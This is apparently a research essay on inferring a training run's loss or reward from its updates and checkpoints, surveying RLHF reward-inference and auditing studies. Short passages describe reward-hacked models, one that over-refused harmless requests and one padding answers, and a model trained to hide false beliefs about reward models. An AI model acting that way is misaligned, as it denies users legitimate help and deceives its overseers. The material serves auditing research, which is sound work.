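These results all assume that the learner gets better at something, which an observer of an undocumented training run might not want to assume. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument carries over directly. They argue that for any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward. In the same way, for any loss and any sequence of updates, some update rule produces those updates from that loss.

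Take the update field −0.2(θ − 3) from the earlier example, and suppose the observer knows it exactly for every θ. All these pairs produce it:

| Update rule | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient descent with α = 0.1 | (θ − 3)² |
| Gradient ascent with α = 0.1 | −(θ − 3)² |
| Newton's method, taking 20% of each full step | (θ − 3)², −(θ − 3)², or any multiple of them |
| Newton's method, taking 60% of each full step | (θ − 3)⁴ |
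| Move by −0.2(θ − 3), whatever the loss | Any constant |

The last pair is the equivalent of Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner and may look like a trick. The Newton rows are harder to dismiss because Newton's method is an ordinary optimiser. It divides the slope of the loss by its curvature. Reversing the sign of the loss reverses the sign of both, so the update stays the same, and even an observer who knows the rule exactly can't tell whether the run is approaching a minimum or a maximum. An observer who knows that the rule is Newton's method, but not what fraction of the full Newton step each update takes, also can't tell a quadratic loss from a quartic one.

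Restricting the rules to those that go downhill determines the gradient's sign but little else. Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a positive-definite matrix, which can stretch and turn the step but never makes it point uphill. If the observer knows only that the rule has this form, an update Δ excludes every gradient g for which ⟨g, Δ⟩ ≥ 0. For every other g, some positive-definite matrix turns −g into Δ. A single update therefore rules out half of the possible gradient directions, whereas an observer who knew the rule was plain gradient descent could infer the exact direction.

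The choice between two standard rules can be enough to change which action seems best. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and their rewards are (0, 1, 1.1). The policy is a softmax, which means that it has one parameter per action, called a logit, and each probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The average reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.91. The plain policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the action's probability times its reward minus the average:

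- Action 1: 0.1 × (0 − 0.91) = −0.091
- Action 2: 0.8 × (1 − 0.91) = 0.072
- Action 3: 0.1 × (1.1 − 0.91) = 0.019

An observer who knows the rule divides each change by the probability, which gives (−0.91, 0.09, 0.19). Adding 0.91 to each recovers the rewards.

Suppose the observer believes that the learner follows the natural gradient, another common rule, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy. The natural gradient multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information. For a softmax policy, this removes the factor of the action's probability, so the logits change in proportion to the rewards, up to a constant. The observer would therefore read the updates as rewards. With the lowest shifted to zero, the inferred rewards are (0, 0.163, 0.110), up to scale. The observer concludes that action 2 is the best, but the best is action 3.

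Observing the policy instead of the logits would not help at this stage. The logit of action 3, the best action, rises by less than the probability-weighted average rise across all actions, so with a learning rate of 1 the action's probability falls from 0.100 to 0.097.

A record longer than two early checkpoints can expose the mistake. With fixed rewards and a fixed learning rate, the natural gradient would change the logits by the same amounts at every step. The plain gradient's next update is (−0.080, 0.063, 0.017), about 12% smaller. An observer who allowed for a falling learning rate might still miss the mistake, since each component is within about 3% of 0.88 times its previous value. Later, when action 1 is less than a tenth as likely as action 3, the average reward exceeds 1 and the logit of action 2 starts to fall. This is clear evidence of the mistake, because no natural-gradient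 learner with the inferred rewards would do that, whatever its learning rate.

### Does the code settle the matter?

Programs that divide the loss from the update rule in different places can produce the same training run. The code is still worth reading when it is available, because it shows where a particular program makes the division, with one function computing the loss and another, the optimiser, updating the parameters.

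Weight decay shows how. Developers often want to keep parameters small. One way is to add a penalty of (λ/2)|θ|² to the loss, known as an L2 penalty. Its gradient is λθ, so gradient descent gives

θ_next = θ − α(∇L(θ) + λθ) = (1 − αλ)θ − α∇L(θ).

Suppose one program adds a penalty of (λ/2)θ² to its loss, while another leaves the loss alone and has the optimiser shrink every parameter by a fraction αλ at each step, where α is the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, both programs make the same updates. If the original loss is (θ − 3)² and λ = 1, both settle at θ = 2, and an observer who integrates the updates finds the loss 1.5(θ − 2)², up to a constant. This is the loss in the first program's code, but in the second program's code the loss is (θ − 3)², and the shrinkage keeps θ from settling at the minimum, θ = 3.

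Loshchilov and Hutter (2019) pointed out in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that adding an L2 penalty to the loss is not equivalent to weight decay for Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too. For example, suppose two parameters both equal 1, their typical gradients are 10 and 0.1, and λ = 0.01. With learning rate α, the penalty shrinks them by about 0.001α and 0.1α per step. If the optimiser applies the decay separately, as AdamW does, both shrink by 0.01α. An observer who knows that the optimiser is some form of Adam can therefore tell from the updates whether the decay is part of the loss or applied separately.

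Even then, one can redraw the boundary. If Adam's estimates of gradient size were constant, with value s_i for parameter i, then AdamW's updates would be those of Adam without decay on the loss

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ s_i θ_i².

The real estimates change during training, so this loss would have to change with them. Most people would rather say that AdamW minimises L with some decay because that description is more convenient, but both descriptions give the same updates.

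In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) distinguishes black-box, white-box and structured white-box access to an agent. Black-box access lets an observer see only the agent's inputs and outputs. White-box access also reveals its internal workings, but not what they represent. Structured white-box access adds labels, such as which component holds the agent's beliefs and which holds its preferences. As in the poker example, adding these labels requires further assumptions. Training code comes with labels because people wrote it, but checkpoints alone don't include them.

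A developer who has the code can also replace the loss, leave the optimiser unchanged and run the program again. If the updates change, the rule depends on its loss, which excludes the last row of the table above. But like a new environment in IRL, a new loss would not distinguish descent on L from ascent on −L, because the sign of the new loss can be reversed in the same way.

### Identifying the learning rule from data

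A robot that assumes the wrong learning rule can lower the learner's reward. Chan and colleagues trained a robot to help one kind of learner and then paired it with others. The ε-greedy learner took the arm that looked best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A robot trained for this learner raised the learner's total reward over 50 rounds by 2.13. A robot trained for Thompson sampling lowered it by 2.18, and one trained for a person who already knew the best arm but sometimes slipped lowered it by 3.95. Some mismatches were mild, since the robot trained for the ε-greedy learner also helped the other three imperfect learners.

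The wrong model also distorts the observer's beliefs about the rewards. After five choices by the ε-greedy learner, the observer assigned the true rewards a log-density of 0.49 under the correct model and −0.23 when it assumed a person who knows the best arm. An observer with no data would have assigned them 0, so using the wrong model was worse than having no observations.

Inferring the learning rule as well would therefore help. *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits* develops two ways to choose among candidate models of how an individual learns, using only the individual's actions. One fits each model on some of the actions and tests its predictions on the rest. The other penalises models for having more parameters. Standard guarantees for independent data do not apply, because a learner's choices depend on its earlier ones, but the paper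 proves error bounds close to the standard ones. It also applies the methods to people learning to sort items into categories.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, whose learning rules are unknown. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) used artificial networks to test whether a learning rule can be identified from measurements. They trained many networks with different learning rules, architectures, losses and settings, and recorded summary statistics of the weights and activity during training. Classifiers trained on these statistics could tell the rules apart, even for architectures that were not in their training data. Activity statistics were more robust than weight statistics when the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units.

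This helps someone who has checkpoints and a short list of likely optimisers. It does not contradict the argument from the table of update rules, because the classifiers had labelled examples and a fixed list of rules to choose from. Descent on L and ascent on −L would have produced identical statistics, so no classifier could have separated them. The list adds the assumption that the run used one of the usual combinations of rule and loss. That assumption is sensible for most real training runs, but it comes from knowing how people train models, not from the updates.

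In *Inferring Learning Rules from Animal Decision-Making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020) estimated how the policies of mice and rats changed from trial to trial in perceptual tasks. They split each change into noise and a part that a learning rule explained. For one group of mice, plain REINFORCE explained 30% of the policy updates on average, and adding baselines raised this to 92%.

The experimenters knew what reward they had given, so they could attribute the improvement to the learning rule. An observer who did not know the reward could have attributed the improvement to a different reward instead, because subtracting a single baseline from every reward has the same effect on the updates as lowering every reward by that amount. As far as this observer could tell, the mice might have had an ordinary reward and a baseline, or no baseline and a dislike of unrewarded trials.

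## Tests on language models whose training reward is known

Researchers can test reward inference on a language model by training it on a reward they know and then trying to recover that reward from it. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

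A recovered reward may be the true reward or another member of the same equivalence class, and training a fresh copy of the starting model on either would give the same result. It may also be only a classifier that sorts the test examples as the true reward does but fails on other examples. All three can achieve high accuracy on a test set, so whether the test can distinguish them depends largely on how the researchers built it.

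### What two checkpoints reveal

Answering a prompt can be treated as a single choice. The prompt x is the state, the whole answer y is the action, and the episode then ends. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policy π maximises

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_before(y|x)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. Here β is the weight of the penalty, whereas in the earlier formulas the entropy bonus had weight 1/β.

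To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π_before(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective leaves β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π = π*. A run that reaches the optimum therefore ends at π*, and

r(x, y) = β log[π_after(y|x)/π_before(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

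Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one polite and one rude, and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. The polite answer gets a reward of 1, the rude one gets 0, and β = 0.5. At the optimum, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying the log ratios of the optimal to the starting probabilities by β gives 0.28 and −0.72, so the observer recovers the reward difference of 1 exactly.

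The last term, β log Z(x), depends only on the prompt, and the observer can't separate it from the reward. This is the potential shaping ambiguity again, reduced to one constant per prompt because each episode has only one step. The log ratio shows which answers to a prompt the reward favours, but not whether rewards are higher for one prompt than for another.

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) showed that every language model defines a reward in this way, according to Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. The formula also works in the other direction. *PoEM* (2026) predicts the result of training on a new reward from models already trained on others. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the optimal policy can be computed by combining the existing policies' log-probabilities.

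### A finished run or an interrupted one

The formula assumes that training reached the optimum. Suppose instead that a run has no penalty and its developers stop it early. Under the natural gradient, t steps with learning rate η raise each answer's logit by ηt·r(x, y), apart from a shift that all answers to the prompt share. So

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_before(y|x) exp(ηt·r(x, y)).

This is exactly the optimum of the penalised objective with β = 1/(ηt). Stopping early has the same effect as a penalty, and doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the training time. With η = 0.1, each of these runs raises the probability of the polite answer from 0.50 to 0.88:

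| Run | Reward gap between the answers | Penalty weight β | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to the optimum | 1 | 0.5 | As many as it takes |
| Trained to the optimum | 2 | 1 | As many as it takes |
| Stopped early | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Stopped early | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Knowing β doesn't fully solve the problem, because a run with a penalty can also stop early. For small steps, the difference between two answers' log ratios is then

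(reward gap/β)(1 − exp(−ηβt)).

With β = 0.5 and 20 steps, this is 1.26 instead of its final value of 2. An observer who assumed the run had finished would infer a reward gap of 0.63 instead of 1.

Checkpoints from the middle of the run help because they show whether the log ratios are still growing or have levelled off. But doubling both the reward and β while halving η leaves every checkpoint unchanged, so the observer still needs to know η or β to find the scale of the reward.

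An observer can rank the answers to a prompt without knowing the scale. Not knowing it matters more if training progresses faster on some prompts than on others, because each prompt then has its own scale. Two prompts with the same reward gap could have log-ratio gaps of 1 and 2, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the second prompt's reward gap was twice as large.

This all holds for the natural gradient. Under the plain policy gradient, two answers can even end up in the wrong order if the run is interrupted, as in the earlier three-action example.

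### Where the log ratio goes wrong

A language model has far too many possible answers for training to reach the optimum on all of them. For most answers, the log ratio reflects the incidental effects of updates on other answers.

Razin and colleagues studied this spread in models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They compared two ways of computing a reward from the same language model. One was the log ratio, and the other was an explicit reward model, which applies a linear function to the language model's internal representation of the answer.

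In a simple test, the researchers trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. The explicit reward models and the log ratios both ranked these answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the log ratios ranked only about 2% correctly, almost always scoring disagreement above agreement.

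This happens because the probabilities a language model assigns to all possible tokens (words or parts of words) at each position in an answer sum to 1. Making one token more likely therefore takes probability from its alternatives, including its synonyms. Training a model to say "yes" can make "certainly" less likely, although any sensible reward for agreement would favour both.

The difference was smaller on realistic data, and its direction varied. After both kinds of model were trained on general chat preferences, log ratios ranked 64.6% of new pairs correctly and explicit reward models ranked 75.2%. On mathematics and code, which neither kind had trained on, log ratios did better, by 72.0% to 62.1%. These models learned from preference pairs, not by RL, so the figures may not carry over to RLHF. But an observer who infers a reward from two checkpoints should expect similar errors wherever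 training stopped before reaching the optimum.

A log ratio can also reveal a reward that the model's behaviour does not. Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer correct answers to a hard puzzle, finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Its log ratios were higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, yet the model never produced a correct route. If correct answers start with a probability of one in a billion, training can make them seven times more likely and they will still almost never appear in a sample. To detect the change, an observer would need to be able to compute the probability of a chosen answer, not just collect samples.

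Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to what the reward favours. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) examines "spurious rewards", which carry little or no information about whether an answer is right but sometimes still change a model's performance. In its controlled experiments, the effect of these rewards depended entirely on which prompts the training used. At the exact optimum, a reward that was the same for every answer would leave the model unchanged. If the model did change, an observer who applied the formula would therefore attribute the change to preferences the reward did not contain.

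*PoEM* reports that policies trained on different rewards often lie close to a low-dimensional space, even when the rewards are not linear combinations of one another. If every run had reached its optimum, the log ratios would vary as much as the rewards, apart from a constant for each prompt. This suggests that training loses some of the differences between rewards. If so, no method could recover those differences from the final models.

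### Recovering a toxicity reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, ran an early test on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used PPO to make the models' text less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then applied maximum-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores the expert's behaviour as far above the alternatives as possible. The recovered reward was a linear function of a language model's internal representation of the text. It correctly classified 84% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

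The choice of training examples made the task easier than inferring an unknown reward. The examples paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the starting model. Choosing pairs this way requires knowing that the reward concerned toxicity, and a classifier trained on them would learn to recognise toxic text whatever the reward had been.

The recovered rewards were also slightly more accurate than the true reward at identifying toxic sentences. This means they were not faithful copies, because a faithful copy would have repeated the true reward's mistakes. According to an appendix, the smaller model's recovered reward caught toxic text that the true reward missed in 8% of cases. It missed half of the toxic test sentences and correctly passed 99.2% of the non-toxic ones. On a balanced test set, those rates give an accuracy of about 75%, not 84%, so they presumably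 come from a different version or threshold. On this evidence, the method found a toxicity classifier that often agrees with the true reward.

The classifier depended to some extent on the trained model. In one set of runs where RLHF had barely changed how toxic the outputs were, the reward recovered from the smaller model performed at chance. It gave toxic and non-toxic sentences almost the same average score, between 406 and 408.

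Those scores can grow that large because the reward has no fixed scale. The loss, as the paper defines it, keeps falling as the gap in reward between preferred and rejected outputs grows, so the size of the reward depends on when the fitting stops. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting and found eight that classified text about equally well but gave it different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text.

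They regard this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. Some of the variety makes no practical difference, like the choice between the kitchen reward and the hall penalty. Differences that remain after adjusting for shift and scale would matter. But all eight rewards come from one fitting run with one set of features, so they probably cover only a small part of the equivalence class.

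Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. Training reduced the smaller model's chance of producing toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7% with the true reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one. The larger model's chance fell from 23.7% to 22.2% and 22.3% respectively, but the true reward had so little effect that matching it is weak evidence that the two rewards are alike. The comparison also covers only toxicity, and rewards that reduce toxicity equally can differ in what else they encourage.

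A smaller experiment from the same paper shows how little a set of samples can reveal about a reward. The model completed sentences with an adjective, earning about 0.5 for a non-toxic one from a list, about −0.5 for a toxic one and 0 for a word on neither list. The log ratios below use the counts as estimates of the probabilities:

| Adjective | Average reward | Out of 500 before RLHF | Out of 500 after RLHF | Log ratio |
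| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-toxic | 0.5 | 217 | 499 | 0.8 |
| On neither list | 0 | 132 | 1 | −4.9 |
| Toxic | −0.5 | 151 | 0 | No finite estimate |

The unlisted words, which were mostly made up, had a reward halfway between those of the other two groups, but after training they were almost as rare as the toxic words. An observer with 500 samples could not tell whether toxic or unlisted words had the lower reward. The model's exact probabilities might show the difference, as might samples from an earlier checkpoint, when both kinds of word were still common.

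### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They again use a toxicity classifier as the true reward in their main experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and one from the starting model, without sorting the answers by toxicity. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, and the method assumes that the trained model's answer is preferred with probability

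σ(α[R(y₁) − R(y₂)]),

where y₁ is the trained model's answer, y₂ is the starting model's, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and α is a constant chosen in advance.

This assumption fits the log-ratio formula. If an observer sees the two answers in random order, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a particular one came from the trained model is σ applied to its log ratio minus the other's. So with enough data and suitable features, αR would approach the log ratio, up to a constant for each prompt.

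The inferred reward scored the trained model's answer higher in 75.2% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77.3% for the 8-billion-parameter one. A perfect reward would not reach 100% on this test, because the trained model and the model it is compared with often give similar answers. In the example with a polite and a rude answer, the trained model's answer is better in 44% of pairs, worse in 6% and the same in the rest. If ties count as half, the true reward would score 69% in that example. An accuracy of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing the highest possible score.

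Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the distribution, using the log determinant of its covariance matrix. They process the data in five rounds, starting each round from the result of the previous one. This lowered the log determinant from −196 with a single round to −897 with five, while accuracy stayed about the same (76.0% and 75.2%). They conclude that the procedure makes the reward more identifiable.

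The reduction is smaller for each weight than for the whole volume. The 1-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-1B, represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each has its own weight, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell from about 0.95 to 0.80. The narrower distribution also may not be closer to the truth. The method fixes the scale in advance through α and the starting distribution, so its uncertainty doesn't account for the possibility that the run stopped early or had a different penalty.

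When Bou and colleagues trained a new model on the average reward inferred in the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken fragments, a problem that measuring the reward's accuracy had not revealed. Training on the rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. Two rewards can therefore agree on ordinary answers but differ greatly on the strange answers a model finds when it optimises a reward.

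An auditor can use the distribution to spot such answers, because its uncertainty grows for text unlike the training data. The reward's variance had a correlation of 0.989 with the text's distance from that data. Much of this correlation is automatic in a linear model with standardised features, since the variance grows with the size of the features. The variance was still useful in practice when the researchers inserted irrelevant marker words, as it separated marked from unmarked outputs far better than a toxicity classifier did.

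### Looking for reward hacking

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the log ratio with a separate neural network. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability that answer i came from the trained model is proportional to exp(R(x, yᵢ)), because the starting model's probabilities and Z(x) cancel. The method therefore needs only samples from the two models. Beigi and colleagues prove that it determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

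Their derivation drops β partway through, so the network learns the true reward divided by β. A developer who trains a new model on the learned reward with the original β would apply too strong a reward whenever β is below 1. The error does not show in RLHF programs that adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, because doubling the reward then doubles β and the final model stays the same.

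The method was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on five different reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The recovered reward agreed with the true one on 84% to 88% of comparisons between answers.

They also trained new models from the same starting point and compared them with the original RLHF model. Training on any reward in the true reward's equivalence class should reproduce that model, apart from random variation in training. The table includes two methods that don't use an explicit reward. Imitation trains the new model on the RLHF model's answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer those answers to the starting model's.

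| Model | Divergence from the RLHF model | True reward earned | Win rate against the RLHF model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| RLHF model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Training on the recovered reward achieved 94% of the original improvement in true reward but removed only about half of the divergence. Some of the remaining divergence may be due to chance, since a second run on the true reward would not produce an identical model either. The recovered reward appears close to the right equivalence class in the respects that the true reward and the judge measure, but the result does not establish that it belongs to that class.

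Beigi and colleagues then look for reward hacking. They split the recovered reward into a sum of contributions from features of the text, and flag the features whose contributions are unusually large on known examples of hacking. One model had learned to write long answers, and its flagged features included repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats. Another refused too many requests, and its flagged features included stock refusals and hedging. Penalising the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that changing those parts of the reward changes the behaviour.

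The free constant for each prompt could still distort the search. If the known examples of hacking come from unusual prompts, a feature may stand out because of the constants the network learned for those prompts. Comparing hacked and normal answers to the same prompts would avoid this. The search also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already suspect what the model is doing wrong.

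### Describing a reward whose scores are available

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) present Obj-Disco in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*. It uses answers from a series of checkpoints to describe a reward in ordinary language, as a weighted list of objectives such as greater clarity or longer answers. They report that it captures over 90% of reward behaviour.

Obj-Disco breaks a known reward into parts that people can understand, rather than inferring a hidden one. This is useful when a developer has a reward model but doesn't know what it encourages. The method chooses objectives to reduce the squared difference between their weighted sum and the true reward's score for each answer, and it uses the remaining errors to decide which answers to examine next. An observer who has only checkpoints could not calculate the difference or the errors.

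Chen and colleagues compute the 90% figure by training a new model on the discovered objectives and dividing the true reward it earns by the true reward of the original trained model. The figure is therefore not the share of the variation in reward that the objectives explain, and it includes reward that the starting model already earned. If the starting model earned 0.70, the original trained model 0.80 and the new model 0.73, the ratio would be 91%, although the new model had made only 30% of the original trained model's improvement.

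The results of Obj-Disco's human study were more modest. Participants saw an answer from the original trained model and chose which of four other models' answers was most similar. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time and the one from the untrained base model 20.6% of the time.

Even with access to the scores, the method can miss something important. In one test, a reward model intended to promote helpfulness also encouraged undesirable behaviour. Obj-Disco listed a misaligned objective, such as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", in 58.8% of 34 trials. A language model simply asked to describe the changes never listed one. Intermediate checkpoints seemed to help. In a small comparison, Obj-Disco found critical misaligned behaviour in three of four trials when it used all the checkpoints, and in one of four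 when it used only the first and last models.

An observer without the scores could try using the log ratio instead, but its unknown scale and sensitivity to wording would carry over to the resulting description.

### Clues and reference runs

Some recent audits look for signs of a model's training objective without reconstructing a reward. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares two models' logits and lists the tokens that training favoured most. For a single token, the difference in logits is the log ratio up to a constant. The researchers applied this method to a model from an earlier auditing game, which its developers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then to hide them. Several of the listed tokens matched these beliefs, including "aluminum", which matched one about chemical elements.

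The researchers could recognise the matches because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without the list would see "Aluminum" and have to work out why training had favoured it. The tokens are good clues about where to look, but many different rewards could have produced them.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses only the models' weights. Its method, TRACE, subtracts a trusted starting checkpoint from an unknown later one and compares the difference with those from two groups of reference runs, one that trained models to comply with harmful requests and one with harmless objectives. The resulting score indicates which group the unknown update resembles more. TRACE is similar to the classifiers that Nayebi and colleagues trained to recognise learning rules, and it does not assume that the run reached an optimum. But it can only place an update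 relative to the objectives in its reference set, and it would still give a score to a run with an entirely different objective.

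## Whether an objective that cannot be identified is still an objective

TRACE and similar audits assume that a training run has an objective to find. Even if an observer knew every update the process could make, several rewards or losses might still fit them, and it is not obvious that the observer would be missing anything.

### Three views of the ambiguity

On a realist view, the ambiguity is only a limit on what an observer without the code can know. Someone wrote a particular reward function into a program, the program evaluated it throughout the run, and anyone with the code can look it up. It also matters in practice which function was used, because two reward functions that produced identical runs may produce different ones once a developer changes some other setting.

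What might be called the class view holds that the equivalence class is itself the objective, and that differences between rewards within the class describe nothing. Similarly, only differences in voltage drive a current, so measuring only those differences leaves out no fact about absolute voltage. A reward affects a model only through the model's updates, so a difference between two rewards that never changes an update can't explain anything about the resulting model.

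On the interpretive view, ascribing an objective to a process is a way of predicting it, and an objective is good to the extent that it predicts well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from this strategy, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance and which treats a thing "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. The view also covers animals and other systems that nobody programmed, and it allows more than one objective to be equally good.

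*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes an interpretation of a system as an imagined environment, which represents what the system believes, and an event that counts as success. The interpretation fits if no other behaviour would make success more likely. The paper proves that every system has an interpretation that fits, and most have many that fit equally well. For a deterministic system, one can always imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which rewards an agent for whatever it does, works in much the same way. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an interpretation is rarely useful, but their framework can't yet rank interpretations.

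Philosophers had long known that different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behavior. Someone carrying an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract water. Donald Davidson and David Lewis worked on this problem in the 1970s. Davidson compared the choice between equally good interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which is close to the class view. Lewis expected further constraints to remove any ambiguity that mattered.

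An interpreter of a training run has similar freedom, since the same updates can fit one loss if we assume the process optimizes one step ahead and a different loss if we assume it optimizes many steps ahead.

### Two shaped rewards, one run

In the two-state world, the original reward gives 1 for staying in B, while the shaped reward gives 9 for arriving there and −10 for leaving. A learner with a perfect critic makes the same updates under both, so the class view seems natural. But if both rewards are stored as tables of numbers, and a developer lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.5 and trains again, the learner behaves differently under each. A realist would say that the rewards were different all along.

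The class of rewards that fit the updates depends on which runs are considered, so there is no single class to call the objective. A defender of the class view can treat the second run as new data, which leaves a smaller class of rewards that fit both runs. Replacing the critic with plain REINFORCE would divide the rewards differently again, because individual updates would then depend on the potential. An auditor who reports a class therefore has to say which changes to the run that class allows for.

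Realism also has a difficulty, because the rewards a program has produced don't determine how it would behave after an edit. Suppose the shaped program computes γΦ(s') − Φ(s) at each step instead of storing a table. At γ = 0.9 it produces exactly the same rewards as the table. At γ = 0.5 it gives 5 for moving to B, −10 for leaving and −4 for staying, and the learner behaves as it would under the original reward. A realist must therefore identify the objective with the expression in the code, not just the values it produced. Even the expression may not single out one loss, since a programmer can put weight decay in either the loss or the optimiser.

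If the first run is the only evidence, an interpreter has no reason to prefer either reward, except that the original is simpler to use. If the interpreter also wants to predict what an edit would do, one reward may give better predictions. An interpreter therefore agrees with the class view about a single run, and with the realist once edits are included. Realism is the more useful assumption for an auditor who wants to know how the next version of a developer's program would behave.

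### A falling quantity without a loss

The spiral process follows no loss, yet x² + y² falls by 18% at every step, so after 50 steps it is about 0.00005 of its starting value. We can therefore predict that the run will end near the origin, even if someone moves the parameters partway through. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) distinguishes learning from other dynamics by whether it improves performance on an objective function, at least on average or in the long run. The spiral process counts as learning by that standard, because it steadily reduces x² + y².

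But the decrease in x² + y² doesn't determine the path. From (1, 0), the spiral goes to (0.9, 0.1), its mirror image goes to (0.9, −0.1), and gradient descent on x² + y² with a suitable step size goes to (0.906, 0). All three lower x² + y² to 0.82.

The falling quantity is also not unique, because the spiral lowers x² + 2y² as well, at every step and from every starting point. The two quantities rank points differently. For example, x² + y² is lower at (0, 1) than at (1.2, 0), but x² + 2y² is higher. Shaped rewards have the same optimal policies, whereas these two quantities rank the same point best, the one where the run ends, but can differ on the order of the others.

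A realist may well find a line labelled "loss" in the code of a temporal-difference learner, but the label is a poor guide to the updates because they don't descend that function. On the class view, the process has no objective because no loss fits the updates. That is a reasonable description of the update field, but it is an odd account of what the program is for, because in the three-room example the same program would have an objective if the agent walked back and forth but not if it walked in a loop.

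The interpretive view fits this case best, but a decreasing quantity is too weak a test for an objective, since a marble rolling to rest in a bowl also loses energy. An interpretation in terms of goals has to explain the behavior better than a mechanical description does. Orseau and colleagues discuss Dennett's example of a falling stone. Someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why its path is a parabola, which physics predicts directly.

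### Formal criteria for having a goal

Orseau and colleagues turn that comparison into a calculation. In their terms, a "device" follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" pursues a goal with some rate of error. They average over many devices and many agents, give the two classes equal prior probability, and use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that an observed system is an agent.

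Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving in a grid world, with four balloons as possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method classed it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as likely as the device explanation. When it headed for one balloon and then switched to another, the method classed it as an agent only if the observer's models allowed for changes of goal. Otherwise, the device explanation fitted better. Orseau and colleagues intend the verdict to depend on the observer's assumptions in this way.

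If we applied the method to gradient descent on (θ − 3)², it would compare "move by −0.2(θ − 3)" with "make (θ − 3)² small". These descriptions are about equally simple, like the two descriptions of a thermostat in Dennett's discussion. For a large network, the shortest mechanical description is probably the training program, which contains the loss. The method could therefore classify a training run as a "device" even though the run has a loss.

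*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses a consistency test instead of comparing predictions. The test is whether a system's internal states could serve as beliefs about a decision problem, and whether its actions would be optimal given those beliefs.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use experiments instead. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Their method changes how each variable responds to the others and records which decision rules change as a result. It also cuts a variable off from its effects to test whether the variable is part of the system's objective or matters only for what it leads to.

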